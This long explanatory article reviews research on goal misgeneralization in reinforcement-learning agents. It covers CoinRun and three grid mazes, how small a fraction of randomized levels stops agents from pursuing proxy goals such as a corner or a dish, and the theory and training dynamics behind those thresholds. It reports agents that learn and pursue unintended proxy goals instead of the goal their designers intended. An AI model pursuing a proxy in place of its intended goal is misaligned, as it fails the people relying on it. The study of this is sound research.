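Mini and colleagues found signals inside the 5×5 network that track the position of the cheese across the maze, so the maze agent's trouble is not a failure to detect such cheese. If the view matters, it must affect what the network does with those signals. An experimenter could check this by showing the mouse only its immediate surroundings, with the cheese in a 5×5 block as before. If the view is responsible, this agent should go for nearby cheese anywhere in the maze.

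Another possible explanation is that missing the object at first loses an agent much more reward in CoinRun than in the maze. A CoinRun character that runs past a coin to the end wall gets nothing unless it turns round. On the way back it may have to climb ledges that it only had to drop from on the way out, and it has had little practice at moving left. A mouse that arrives in the corner is often only a few squares from the cheese and can still get it with a small loss of reward.

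The walls weaken this explanation but don't refute it. Because the maze has no loops, the only path between two squares on either side of a wall may be long. Cheese three squares from the corner could lie at the end of a branch that splits off near the start, and a mouse that went to the corner first would have to go most of the way back. Even a 5×5 block must therefore produce some levels where going to the corner first means a long detour. These levels may be why the 5×5 agent sought cheese as often as it did. One could test the explanation by ending the episode without reward whenever the mouse reaches the exact corner and the cheese is elsewhere. If the penalty for the mistake matters, agents should then stop going to the corner first at smaller block sizes.

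The remaining possible explanation is how easily the agent can learn a proxy that still works after the object starts to move. Running right is about the simplest proxy possible, but it loses too much reward once the coin moves within the strip. To get the rewards in training and still ignore coins elsewhere, the agent would need a rule like "go for coins, but only in the last fifth of the level". The screen does not show how long the level is, so for most of the way the agent has little evidence of whether the last fifth has begun. Going for every coin is a simpler rule and earns the same reward in training. In the maze, the mouse can see the upper right corner from the first step, so "head for the upper right, then take the cheese" is easy to follow.

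This explanation predicts a result that the others can't easily account for. If the CoinRun screen had a bar showing how much of the level the character had crossed, the agent could easily learn to pursue coins only near the end. Agents trained with this bar and with coins only in the last 20% of the level should then ignore more of the coins in the first 80%, even though the coins would be just as far away and missing one in training would lose just as much reward as before.

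## How small a fraction is enough in other maze games?

In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, agents pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough. The researchers tested fractions as small as 0.001%, so their results cover the range between 0 and 2% that Langosco and colleagues did not test in CoinRun, though in different games.

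They trained these agents by domain randomization, which is ordinary training on levels drawn from one fixed distribution, as a baseline for newer methods that pick out levels where the agent does badly. Their mathematical results show that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal when distinguishing levels are rare enough, but they don't give the threshold for a particular game, so it has to be found by experiment.

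### Three games on one grid

All three games use a 13×13 grid. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, which produces scattered blocks rather than corridors, so there are usually several routes between two squares. The mouse starts on a random open square and has at most 128 steps. The agent sees the whole grid as a stack of yes-or-no maps, called channels. One channel marks the walls, another marks the mouse, and the rest mark the objects.

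| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Randomized levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese on any open square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together on a random square | Cheese and dish on separately chosen random squares |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

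Cheese in the Corner is modeled on the Procgen maze but has none of its tiny mazes, in which every position is close to the corner.

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, but only the cheese brings a reward. The researchers gave the dish six identical channels and the cheese only one, to encourage agents to follow the dish and so produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. The game is loosely based on an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diamond and then offered them a red diamond and a yellow line. The intended goal was the shape, but the agents tended to go to the yellow line.

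In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a reward of 1 and uses up a key. In levels with three keys and ten chests, a mouse that collects keys for their own sake behaves much like one that collects them to open chests, because every key can open a chest. In levels with ten keys and three chests, seven keys are useless. The program scatters the objects at random in both kinds of level, so "randomized" fits this game only loosely. Here α is the share of training levels with ten keys and three chests.

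### New levels in every batch

The agents trained with PPO and used the same basic network design as the CoinRun agents, also without memory. They trained for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. At each fraction, the researchers ran training eight times in Cheese in the Corner, three times in Cheese on a Dish and five times in Keys and Chests.

Langosco and colleagues had reused 100,000 levels throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels for every batch. The agent plays 256 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each, the network updates, and the program generates the next batch. If each copy gets one new level per batch, 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels. The randomized ones then number roughly as follows:

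| Randomized fraction | Randomized levels per batch | Randomized levels in 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 16,000 |
| 3% | 7.7 | 47,000 |
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |

This design removes two of the doubts about the CoinRun experiment. An agent gains nothing by memorizing a rare level, because it is very unlikely to see that level again. Every batch also comes from the same mixture, so the rare levels are spread throughout training rather than grouped at the beginning or end.

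In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested eleven fractions: 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 100%. The computing time they report for all their main experiments, about 1,200 GPU hours, is consistent with eleven fractions in each of the other two games as well. Between 0.001% and 10%, each fraction is about three times the one before. This spacing can show whether a threshold is nearer to 0.1% or 10%, but it cannot distinguish a threshold of 4% from one of 9%.

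### What a good score looks like

After training, each agent played 256 randomized levels for 512 steps each, long enough for at least four episodes per level. The score is the average return. In the two cheese games, reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, which discounting reduces only to about 0.99 when the cheese is 12 steps away, so the score is close to the share of episodes in which the mouse gets the cheese.

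Even a perfect mouse would not score 1, because walls sometimes cut it off from the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, this happens in about 7% of randomized levels and about 18% of ordinary ones, because the corner square has only two neighbors and is easy to wall in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore treat the score of agents trained at α = 100% as the highest that can be expected, since those agents trained on exactly the kind of level used in the test.

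With 7% of the levels unsolvable, the maximum score in Cheese in the Corner should be about 0.92. An agent that scored 0.80 would then get the cheese in about 87% of the solvable levels. The maximum in Cheese on a Dish is probably similar or slightly lower, because stepping on the dish ends the episode, so the dish can also block the way to the cheese.

A capable agent with the wrong goal should succeed by accident much less often in this maze than in CoinRun, where the scripted runner got 55.5% of the coins that way. A mouse on its way to the corner crosses about 12 of the roughly 127 open squares, so it should run into randomly placed cheese about one time in ten. It may find more if it keeps moving after it arrives. A middling score is therefore better evidence here that the agent sometimes goes for the cheese.

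### About 10% in two games and about 1% in the third

In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralized until the fraction reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, they were robust from about 1%. These percentages are approximate partly because Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only some fractions. They also report the scores only as curves and set no cut-off for calling an agent robust, so the percentages depend on a judgment about where a rising curve is high enough.

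The next smaller fraction was 3% in the first two games and 0.3% in the third. If agents trained at 3% in Cheese in the Corner still mostly went to the corner, the threshold could be anywhere from just above 3% to 10%. One ordinary training run in this game takes about 40 minutes on an A100, a newer graphics processor than the one used for CoinRun. Eight runs at each of four fractions between 3% and 10% would narrow the range in about 21 hours, less time than a single CoinRun run took in 2021.

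The number of training runs also limits how precisely a threshold can be read from the curves. With three runs in Cheese on a Dish, one run that learns the wrong goal can lower the average by almost a third of the ceiling. The choice of test levels matters less, because testing on 256 levels leaves a chance error of at most about 3 percentage points in one agent's success rate. These errors are too small to explain why one game needed ten times the fraction of another, but they could easily move a threshold by one step on the grid.

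The contrast between the two cheese games is the most informative, because they share the grid, the learning method, the network design and the length of training. The dish's six channels should have made the proxy harder to dislodge, yet agents gave it up at a tenth of the fraction. (When the researchers changed the number of channels, or trained for longer, the threshold shifted further.)

One possible reason is that in ordinary levels of Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish sit together on a different square each time, so the network already has to learn how to reach a marked square anywhere in the maze. Rare levels with the two objects apart only have to change which marker the network relies on. Ordinary levels in Cheese in the Corner have a single destination, so the network gets no practice at steering toward cheese elsewhere and has to learn that from the rare levels too.

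This explanation does not apply directly to Keys and Chests, where the objects are scattered in every level and agents still needed about 10%. The matching figure may be a coincidence, because the game differs from the cheese games in several ways. The mouse has to visit objects in a sensible order, the agents trained for twice as long, and their training included a bonus for varied actions that was ten times as strong.

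### Did the agents have the wrong goal or just play badly?

A low score on randomized levels could also mean that the agents were lost or confused. To check this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the same agents on 256 ordinary levels and rescored the randomized levels using a reward for the proxy goal instead of the intended one. They did not use this proxy reward in training.

In the two cheese games, agents did well on ordinary levels at every fraction, so they could still navigate a maze. They could have gotten lost in unfamiliar levels, but then they would have reached neither the cheese nor the proxy. Instead, the proxy score was high where the true score was low, and it fell as the true score rose.

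The check is clearest in Cheese on a Dish, where reaching either object ends the episode. The mouse can therefore reach at most one of them, except in the rare cases where both land on the same square. Subtracting both scores from 100% gives roughly the share of episodes in which the mouse reached neither, either because it failed or because walls made both unreachable.

In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy reward is 1 for the first visit to the top left corner, and a mouse that goes there can still get the cheese afterwards. On an open grid, going straight to the cheese takes about 9 steps on average, and going by way of the corner takes about 24. The detour lowers the value of the cheese only from about 0.99 to about 0.98, so it would be hard to detect from the true score alone. A mouse that usually made this detour would score high on both goals. But the proxy score fell as the true score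 rose, so the agents trained at high fractions cannot generally have been visiting the corner first.

The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests. The researchers had difficulty defining a proxy goal there, so they instead reported the average number of keys the mouse carried. A test level has at most three chests to open, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected some it cannot use. But a mouse that wanders aimlessly will also pick up keys, because there are ten in the maze.

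It is also unclear why collecting too many keys should lower the score by much. If a mouse spends 40 extra steps gathering keys before it opens its first chest, each chest loses only about 4% of its value. A mouse that efficiently took all ten keys and then opened the three chests would score nearly as well as the best possible mouse, provided it finished within 128 steps. A clearly lower score means that the mouse left chests unopened, perhaps because it kept heading for keys or because it was bad at finding chests when there were few. The agents had trained mostly on levels with ten chests, where one is usually close by. Counting the episodes in which a mouse holding a key passed up a nearby chest would help separate these explanations.

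The one exception to agents playing well on ordinary levels was also in Keys and Chests. Agents trained at α = 100%, with all the ordinary levels replaced, did worse on ordinary levels because they had never seen a level in which keys were scarce.

### Why these figures do not line up neatly with CoinRun's 2%

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the CoinRun experiment as showing that 2% random goal placement prevents goal misgeneralization. "Prevents" is too strong, since the failure still happened about a third as often.

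| | CoinRun | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction reported as sufficient | 2% | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |
| Next smaller fraction tested | 0% | 3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Training levels | 100,000, reused | About 1.6 million | About 1.6 million | About 3.1 million |
| Training runs per fraction | Not stated | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The CoinRun figure is based on a lenient standard, under which an agent succeeds if it goes for the object in more than half of the levels. By that standard, the threshold in Cheese in the Corner might be 3% instead of 10%. Some of the apparent fivefold gap between the two games may therefore come from using different standards for success. It is also unclear whether CoinRun needs more or less randomization than Cheese on a Dish, because the CoinRun threshold could be well below 1%.

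The maze results rule out 2% as a safe rule for other games. At 1% in Cheese in the Corner, agents met about 16,000 different randomized levels, eight times as many as CoinRun agents met at 2%, and still pursued the wrong goal. CoinRun agents played each of their 2,000 levels about ten times, so the two groups played a similar number of randomized episodes, but the maze agents still learned the intended goal less well.

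Comparing how often each proxy misses the goal in training leads to the same conclusion. In CoinRun at 2% random placement, an agent that always runs right misses the coin in at most 0.9% of training levels. In Cheese in the Corner at 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner misses reachable cheese in about 0.8% of levels, excluding those where it finds the cheese by accident. In Cheese on a Dish at 1%, a mouse that always goes to the dish misses the cheese in about 0.9% of levels. By these rough estimates, the three proxies fail about equally often. That failure rate was enough to change most of the agents' behavior in CoinRun and Cheese on a Dish, but not in Cheese in the Corner.

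### Some features attract agents more than others

If agents give up some proxies more easily than others that lose them the same amount of reward, the type of proxy may partly explain the difference. A later maze study is relevant, although it did not vary the fraction of randomized levels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. They then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested each agent on 276 different pairs, for 100 episodes each.

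An agent trained only on red crosses never has to choose between a red ring and a black cross during training. This corresponds to α = 0, because the two candidate goals, color and shape, always occur together. The researchers found that shape usually mattered more than color when the agent had to choose between them. Of all the features, agents preferred crosses the most and black the least.

The agents' choices were also fairly consistent, even though they had no training on such choices. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object so that, in any pair, the agent should reach the higher-scoring object more often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so most of the time the agents had something like a ranking of objects.

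This makes it plausible that the threshold depends on which feature is the proxy. It might take more distinguishing levels to turn an agent away from a cross than from the color black. The study does not establish this, because a preference that appears without any distinguishing levels might still disappear quickly once there are a few.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained agents on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Agents stayed somewhat attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them. In these runs, the maze contained only the current goal object, so agents were never penalized in the second stage for preferring the old one. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The order of training levels may therefore matter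 as well as their proportions, and a threshold measured with rare levels spread evenly through training may not hold if they all come at the end.

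## Why can a rare placement change the goal, and why can it fail to?

An agent that always pursues the proxy loses reward only in distinguishing levels. If these are rare, its average reward stays close to the best possible, and it may still be pursuing the proxy when training ends. If they are common enough, always pursuing the proxy loses too much reward for the agent to count as well trained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. The theorem explains why the randomized fraction matters, but not why one maze game needed ten times the fraction of another. That difference probably depends on how easily the agent learns each goal and on whether it ever discovers that reaching the object earns reward.

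### Sorting levels by what the proxy can cost

The theory scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy earns, both under the intended goal. A policy is proxy-optimal in a level if no other policy earns a higher return there under the proxy goal.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every proxy-optimal policy has zero regret in it.
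- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy has a regret greater than C, where C is a number the analyst chooses.

Every level belongs to one of the two classes when C = 0, but when C = 0.5, a level where pursuing the proxy can lose the agent at most 0.3 belongs to neither.

The words "at least one" make the second definition a worst case. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that goes straight to the corner is proxy-optimal whether it then stays there or fetches the cheese. Its regret is close to 1 if it stays and perhaps 0.01 if it fetches the cheese. The level counts as 0.9-distinguishing because of the mouse that stays, even if training produces the one that fetches the cheese. A level also counts as distinguishing if walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese, because every policy is then equally good under the proxy goal, including one that avoids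 the cheese.

The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger value, β, among the levels the agent meets after training. The rest are non-distinguishing. In the experiments, β is the share in the randomized test set. For Cheese in the Corner, β is about 0.92, because the mouse can't reach the cheese in about 7% of the levels and the cheese lands in the corner in just under 1%.

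### How a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal

Training takes a limited number of steps, so it usually ends with a policy slightly worse than the best one. The theory represents this gap with a tolerance ε and calls a policy ε-optimal if its average training return is within ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if α ≤ ε, some ε-optimal policy will, after training, pursue the proxy perfectly and get an average return more than βC below the best possible.

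The proof constructs such a policy. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy copies a proxy-optimal policy with regret greater than C, which exists by definition. In every other level, it copies any proxy-optimal policy. A single policy can do this because, in the theory, it can observe which level it is in.

In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing ones it can lose at most 1, the whole return. Its average loss is therefore

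(1 − α) × 0 + α × (at most 1) ≤ α ≤ ε,

so it is ε-optimal. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, for an average loss greater than βC.

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.92 and C = 0.9, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.82 on the test levels.

The theorem establishes what is possible, and the paper states explicitly that it does not model which policy training prefers. A policy that always goes to the cheese has no loss, so it is also ε-optimal, and nothing in the proof favors the policy with the wrong goal. The constructed policy might be so intricate that no network would learn it.

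Nor can a designer look up ε and set α just above it. The tolerance is not a setting in the training program. It stands for whatever imperfection training leaves behind, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not estimate it for their agents. (They also prove a guarantee for training that minimizes the worst-case regret instead of the average loss.)

### When the loss becomes too large

Conversely, suppose a policy loses at least C in every distinguishing level. If these levels make up a share α of the training levels, its average loss is at least αC. The policy is therefore not ε-optimal when α > ε/C.

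For example, if ε = 0.01 and C = 0.5, Theorem 1 guarantees that some ε-optimal policy has the wrong goal when α is at most 1%. When α is above 2%, no ε-optimal policy can lose half the return or more in every distinguishing level. Between 1% and 2%, whether a policy that does so can be ε-optimal depends on how much more than C it loses.

This rules out only policies that pursue the proxy in *every* distinguishing level. A policy might pursue it in a share q of them, lose L on average in those, and go for the object in the rest. Its average loss is then αqL, and it stays ε-optimal as long as

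q ≤ ε / (αL).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the policy can pursue the proxy in all the distinguishing levels at α = 1%, in half of them at 2% and in a tenth of them at 10%. These are upper limits, and an agent may do better. They show why a strict standard of success can require an α several times larger than a lenient one does, even at the same tolerance.

The converse also assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. In the mazes it can, so the best policy does as well as possible in every level. In CoinRun, the agent can't know whether a coin lies on a high platform outside its view, so even the best policy must lose something in some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this loss the irreducible regret. It must be subtracted from the average loss before that loss is compared with ε, so, all else being equal, the proxy should survive up to a somewhat higher fraction in CoinRun than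 in a fully visible game.

Everything else is evidently not equal, because agents changed their behavior at a smaller fraction in CoinRun than in Cheese in the Corner. The two cheese games are even clearer evidence against a single tolerance, because ignoring the cheese loses about the same amount of reward in both, yet one threshold is about ten times the other. Either training leaves a different ε in each game, or it does not choose evenly among the policies within ε.

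### Many small losses or a few total ones

The theory puts the two ways of moving the object, randomizing a fraction of levels or widening the region, on one scale. If the mouse reaches the cheese on step d, its return is γ^(d−1), with γ = 0.999 in both the Procgen maze and Cheese in the Corner, leaving aside the scale of the reward. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away, and the mouse makes a 10-step detour through the corner before fetching it. Its loss is

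0.999^19 − 0.999^29 ≈ 0.9812 − 0.9714 ≈ 0.0098.

If 96% of the levels are like this, the average loss is about 0.009. A mouse that never gets the cheese in 1% of the levels, and goes straight to it in the others, loses about 0.0098 on average. The two hardly differ by the standard of Theorem 1.

The figure of 96% is the share of levels in which a 5×5 block puts the cheese off the exact corner. On an open grid, going by way of the corner adds about 8 steps on average for such a block, so a 10-step detour is realistic. Longer detours cost more:

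| Extra steps in 96% of levels | Average loss | Share of levels with a total miss that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.019 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 0.037 | 3.8% |

A 5×5 block moved the cheese about eight times as far on average as a 2% fraction did, but it put only about half as much reward at stake for a mouse that checks the corner first. This helps explain why maze agents kept relying on the corner until the block was quite large.

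A designer could penalize detours more by discounting rewards more steeply. With γ = 0.99, the same 10-step detour reduces the return by about 0.079, eight times as much. Missing the cheese entirely would reduce the return slightly less than before, because the discounted reward for reaching it would be smaller.

Two mistakes with the same average loss need not be equally easy to learn from. A total miss lowers the return by about 0.98 in a single episode, which stands out immediately. A detour lowers it by 0.0098, which may be smaller than the critic's ordinary errors. If the critic is typically off by 0.1 in either direction, the agent needs about a hundred episodes before the average error is as small as the effect of the detour. But detours are possible in nearly every level, so a batch of 256 levels contains more than two hundred examples.

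### How often the agent meets a distinguishing level

In the three grid games, each batch contains 256 levels. Treating every randomized level as distinguishing, which is slightly too generous, gives these numbers over the roughly 6,100 batches of a 200-million-step run:

| Randomized fraction | Distinguishing levels per batch | Batches with none | Batches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 77% | About 1,400 |
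| 1% | 2.6 | 8% | About 5,600 |
| 10% | 26 | Practically none | About 6,100 |

At α = 0.1%, the agent meets about one distinguishing level every four batches, so most updates contain no evidence against the proxy, whereas at 10% every update contains some.

Rarity slows learning, but it can't be the only obstacle. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. With the settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it stops rewarding increases in an action's probability beyond about a tenth of its current value per batch. Suppose a mouse has a 1% probability of turning toward the cheese at some junction. If each batch with a distinguishing level raised that probability by a tenth, it would reach about 50% after 41 such batches. Even at α = 0.1%, that would take only about 180 batches in total, or 3% of the run.

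That is the best case, in which the mouse can learn the same thing from every distinguishing level and gets the cheese often enough to learn it. In reality, each rare level may have a different junction, and the mouse may go to the corner without ever trying the other path.

### Some goals are easier to learn than others

Theorem 1 makes no distinction among policies within ε, but Langosco and colleagues argue that training favors some over others. They think diverse training levels and usable proxies are both so common that the outcome depends mostly on which goal the network and the learning method favor. For two reasons, they expect proxies to be easier to learn.

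A proxy may depend on features that are simpler or that the network learns more readily. For example, a mouse that always heads up and left toward the same corner does not need to locate the cheese, while one that pursues the cheese must detect it and choose a different route for each position.

The other is that a proxy may be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often than it receives the true reward. Langosco and colleagues use this to explain why agents in their own version of Keys and Chests learned to collect keys for their own sake. Picking up a key gives no reward, but density could plausibly still matter through the critic. Once the critic has learned that a mouse with a key usually opens a chest soon afterwards, its estimate rises whenever the mouse picks up a key, and PPO strengthens the moves that led there as if the key had been a small reward.

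Density does not help explain why agents learn to go to the corner, or to the end of a CoinRun level, because in ordinary levels they reach the place and the object at the same moment. For those games, the argument relies only on simplicity.

Langosco and colleagues expect this, but they did not measure how hard each goal was to learn. The grid games provide some support, since adding channels that show the dish makes agents much more likely to follow it without changing α or the reward at stake.

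### A simple policy can come first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured simplicity in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They used an open version of Cheese in the Corner, an 11×11 grid with no inner walls, and the same basic network without the critic.

The agents improved in stages. Soon after training began, they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then went through a second long phase in which they headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, they switched fairly suddenly to going straight to the cheese. If training had stopped during the second phase, it would have produced an agent that seeks the corner.

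The researchers measured complexity by estimating the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how precisely training has to set the network's weights for the policy to perform as it does. A low value means many nearby settings work equally well. Across 25 training runs with α = 0.6, the estimates averaged 28 for the first phase, 126 for the corner-seeking phase and 329 for the cheese-seeking phase.

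Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs all policies against the evidence so far, as in Bayesian statistics. After n episodes, it favors policies for which

n × (average regret) + (complexity) × log n

is small. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with some regret can win at first and must lose eventually. The switch comes when

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

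The difference in regret is proportional to α. In the open grid, a mouse that only moves up and left misses about 71% of randomly placed cheeses, so with little discounting it loses about 0.7α on average. The complexity estimates above differ by 329 − 126 = 203. With these values, the learner would switch after about 30,000 episodes at α = 10%, 370,000 at 1% and 4.4 million at 0.1%. At α = 0, the two policies have the same regret, so the learner never switches.

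On this account, if distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the learner needs about twelve times as many episodes to drop the proxy. A rare placement can therefore fail because training ends too soon.

The absolute numbers can't be used to estimate the thresholds. In the walled game, agents trained at 1% still sought the corner after about 1.6 million levels, more than four times the predicted 370,000. Walls make it harder to find a route to the cheese, which should widen the gap in complexity. Elliott and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has worked out how their idealized learner relates to training by gradient descent. They tested α only between 0.4 and 0.7, far above the fractions discussed here. At the two highest of these values with γ = 0.99, the agents skipped the corner-seeking phase.

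### Does a settled agent ever try the alternative?

The idealized learner can evaluate policies other than the one it follows, but an actual agent learns only from what it does. If it has settled on going to the corner, it may rarely experience what happens when it goes to the cheese instead.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, studied how this narrowing of experience leads agents to rely on unreliable cues. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color. It can remember the signal, but once it takes a separate path for each color, its location alone reveals which goal is correct. The researchers trained agents with PPO and then added ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents' performance dropped, as one would expect if they no longer relied on the signal. All the squares and moves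 involved had been available in training, but the agents had stopped experiencing the cases that would have corrected the habit.

Suau and colleagues distinguish their case, in which the agent's own behavior creates the misleading pattern, from that of Langosco and colleagues, whose training levels tied the object to a place by design. Both effects can occur when random placement is rare. The designers usually put the cheese in the corner, which makes the corner a good guess, and the agent's habit of going there then keeps it from reaching most of the cheese placed elsewhere.

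How much this hurts depends on the learning method. Elliott and colleagues used REINFORCE without a critic, an older and simpler method than PPO. It strengthens actions in proportion to the reward that follows them, so an episode in which the mouse waits in an empty corner changes nothing. With PPO, if the critic predicts a reward in the corner and none comes, the moves that led there become less likely. But in the mazes the critic's input includes the whole grid, so it can learn to predict no reward when the cheese is elsewhere. Once it does, the missing reward no longer makes those moves less likely, and the mouse has to reach the cheese by chance to learn that going there is better.

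As a rough calculation, suppose a settled mouse makes a given move away from its usual route 2% of the time, and gets one chance per level. At α = 1%, it meets about 16,000 randomized levels. Across those levels, it would reach the cheese about 320 times on average if that always took one such move, but only about 0.1 times if it took three in a row.

The real odds are better, because the mouse moves almost at random early in training and later has over a hundred steps to wander after it reaches the corner. But a wandering mouse would mostly find cheese near the corner, which would do less to teach it to cross the maze.

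Agents find randomly placed coins by chance more easily in CoinRun. A character running to the right often hits one, and a single extra jump may be enough to reach another. These chance pickups probably matter more than the missing reward when the agent reaches the end wall without the coin. When PPO evaluates an action, it gives less weight to the critic's later prediction errors, and Langosco and colleagues set that weight to shrink by a factor of about 0.95 per step. An error 20 steps later counts for about 35% of its size, and one 100 steps later for about 0.5%. If the coin was 100 steps before the wall, the missing reward does almost nothing to discourage running past it. The critic can't learn to lower its prediction soon after the agent passes the coin either, because once the coin is out of view the level looks like any other.

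Taking the coin, by contrast, brings an immediate reward. With the wall 100 steps away, discounting should limit the critic's estimate to at most about 9 points. The coin brings 10, so training makes the jump that reached it more likely. The critic's estimates also don't initially depend on the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, and for an agent trained with the coin always at the end, a visible coin made no significant difference. An early coin should therefore bring more reward than the critic estimated.

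Chance discoveries can't explain all the differences between games. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches the dish, so it can't wander afterward. This should make the cheese harder to discover than in Cheese in the Corner, yet agents needed a much smaller fraction of random placements. Their practice at steering to a different square in every level may have outweighed the disadvantage.

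An old goal can also interfere with learning a new one, even when the agent reaches the new object regularly. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another that shared its color or shape, the agents came to value the shared feature more and valued the new feature much less than when the two objects had nothing in common. An agent that already reaches an object because it is red gains little by also learning that it is a ring.

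In a simple model, the probability p that the agent goes to the object is a logistic function of the total value it places on the object's features. A small increase in the value of one feature then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The incentive to learn a new feature is therefore about 25 times weaker for an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time than for one that succeeds half the time.

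The corner could suppress learning about the cheese in the same way, since going there is all the mouse needs to do in ordinary levels. The effect should be weaker in distinguishing levels, where going to the corner no longer leads to the cheese. Brown and Young's second stage had no equivalent of these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included them from the first batch, so their agents never had a period without them in which to settle on the proxy. Training an agent at α = 0 first and then raising the fraction to 10% would show whether breaking an established habit takes more distinguishing levels than preventing a new one.

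## How much does the threshold move when the experiment changes?

The thresholds of about 1, 2 and 10% come from experiments with different training lengths, ways of showing the game to the agent, and tests. Changing any of these can move a threshold a lot. In Cheese on a Dish, longer training lowered the threshold from about 1% to about 0.1%, and making the dish less prominent in the agent's input may have lowered it even more.

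### Training for longer

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from the usual 200 million steps to 1,500 million, testing the agents every 100 million steps. They did three training runs at each fraction. At α = 0.1%, agents still followed the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training went on. The extra steps helped less as the fraction got smaller, and below 0.1% even 1,500 million steps were not enough to stop agents from following the dish.

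Perhaps agents simply need to meet a certain number of rare levels, however long that takes. If each copy of the game gets a new level every 128 steps, the totals are roughly these:

| Randomized fraction | Randomized levels in 200 million steps | Randomized levels in 1,500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 160 | 1,200 |
| 0.03% | 470 | 3,500 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| 0.3% | 4,700 | 35,000 |
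| 1% | 16,000 | 120,000 |

After 200 million steps, placing the goal randomly in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from learning the proxy goal, but 0.3% was too little. If only the number of random-goal levels matters, agents need between 4,700 and 16,000 of them. At 0.1%, agents have seen 4,700 after 600 million steps and 16,000 after 2 billion, which fits their gradual improvement. At 0.03%, they have seen only 3,500 by the end of training, which fits their failure. The poor results at the smallest fractions may just mean that training stopped too early.

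Abdel Sadek and colleagues relate the result to their Theorem 1. Longer training should leave a smaller gap ε between the agent's policy and the best one, so a policy that follows the dish stops being good enough at a smaller α. This is compatible with an explanation based on counting levels, since training on more rare levels is one way to shrink the gap.

For a designer who can generate more rare levels, doing so is a better first step than training for longer. Training for 1,500 million steps takes about five hours on an A100, compared with 40 minutes for the shorter run. At α = 0.1%, the longer run gives the agent 12,000 rare levels, fewer than the shorter run does at α = 1%.

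The researchers did not extend training in the other two games. If agents in Cheese in the Corner also need a fixed number of levels with randomly placed cheese, 7.5 times as much training would lower the threshold from about 10% to about 1.3%.

### Limiting where the moved cheese can go

The randomized levels of Cheese in the Corner normally put the cheese on any open square. In a follow-up experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in these levels to a c×c block around the top left corner, and left it in the corner itself in all other levels. Randomized levels made up 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training levels, and the blocks ranged from 2×2 to 12×12. The researchers then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. They did three training runs for each block size at 0.3%, and one for each at the other fractions.

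Ordinary training produced low scores for every block size, but all four fractions were too small to show whether block size matters. Even when the cheese can be placed anywhere, ordinary training needs about 10% random placement in this game. Agents also failed with a 12×12 block, which covers 85% of the 13×13 grid and so barely restricts placement. Repeating the experiment at 10% or more, where agents succeed without the restriction, would show whether a smaller block raises the threshold.

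A small block would probably make things worse. If the rare placements all fall within a 5×5 block, a mouse that goes to the corner, searches the block and ignores cheese anywhere else loses very little reward in training. But in the test, about 85% of the squares lie outside the block.

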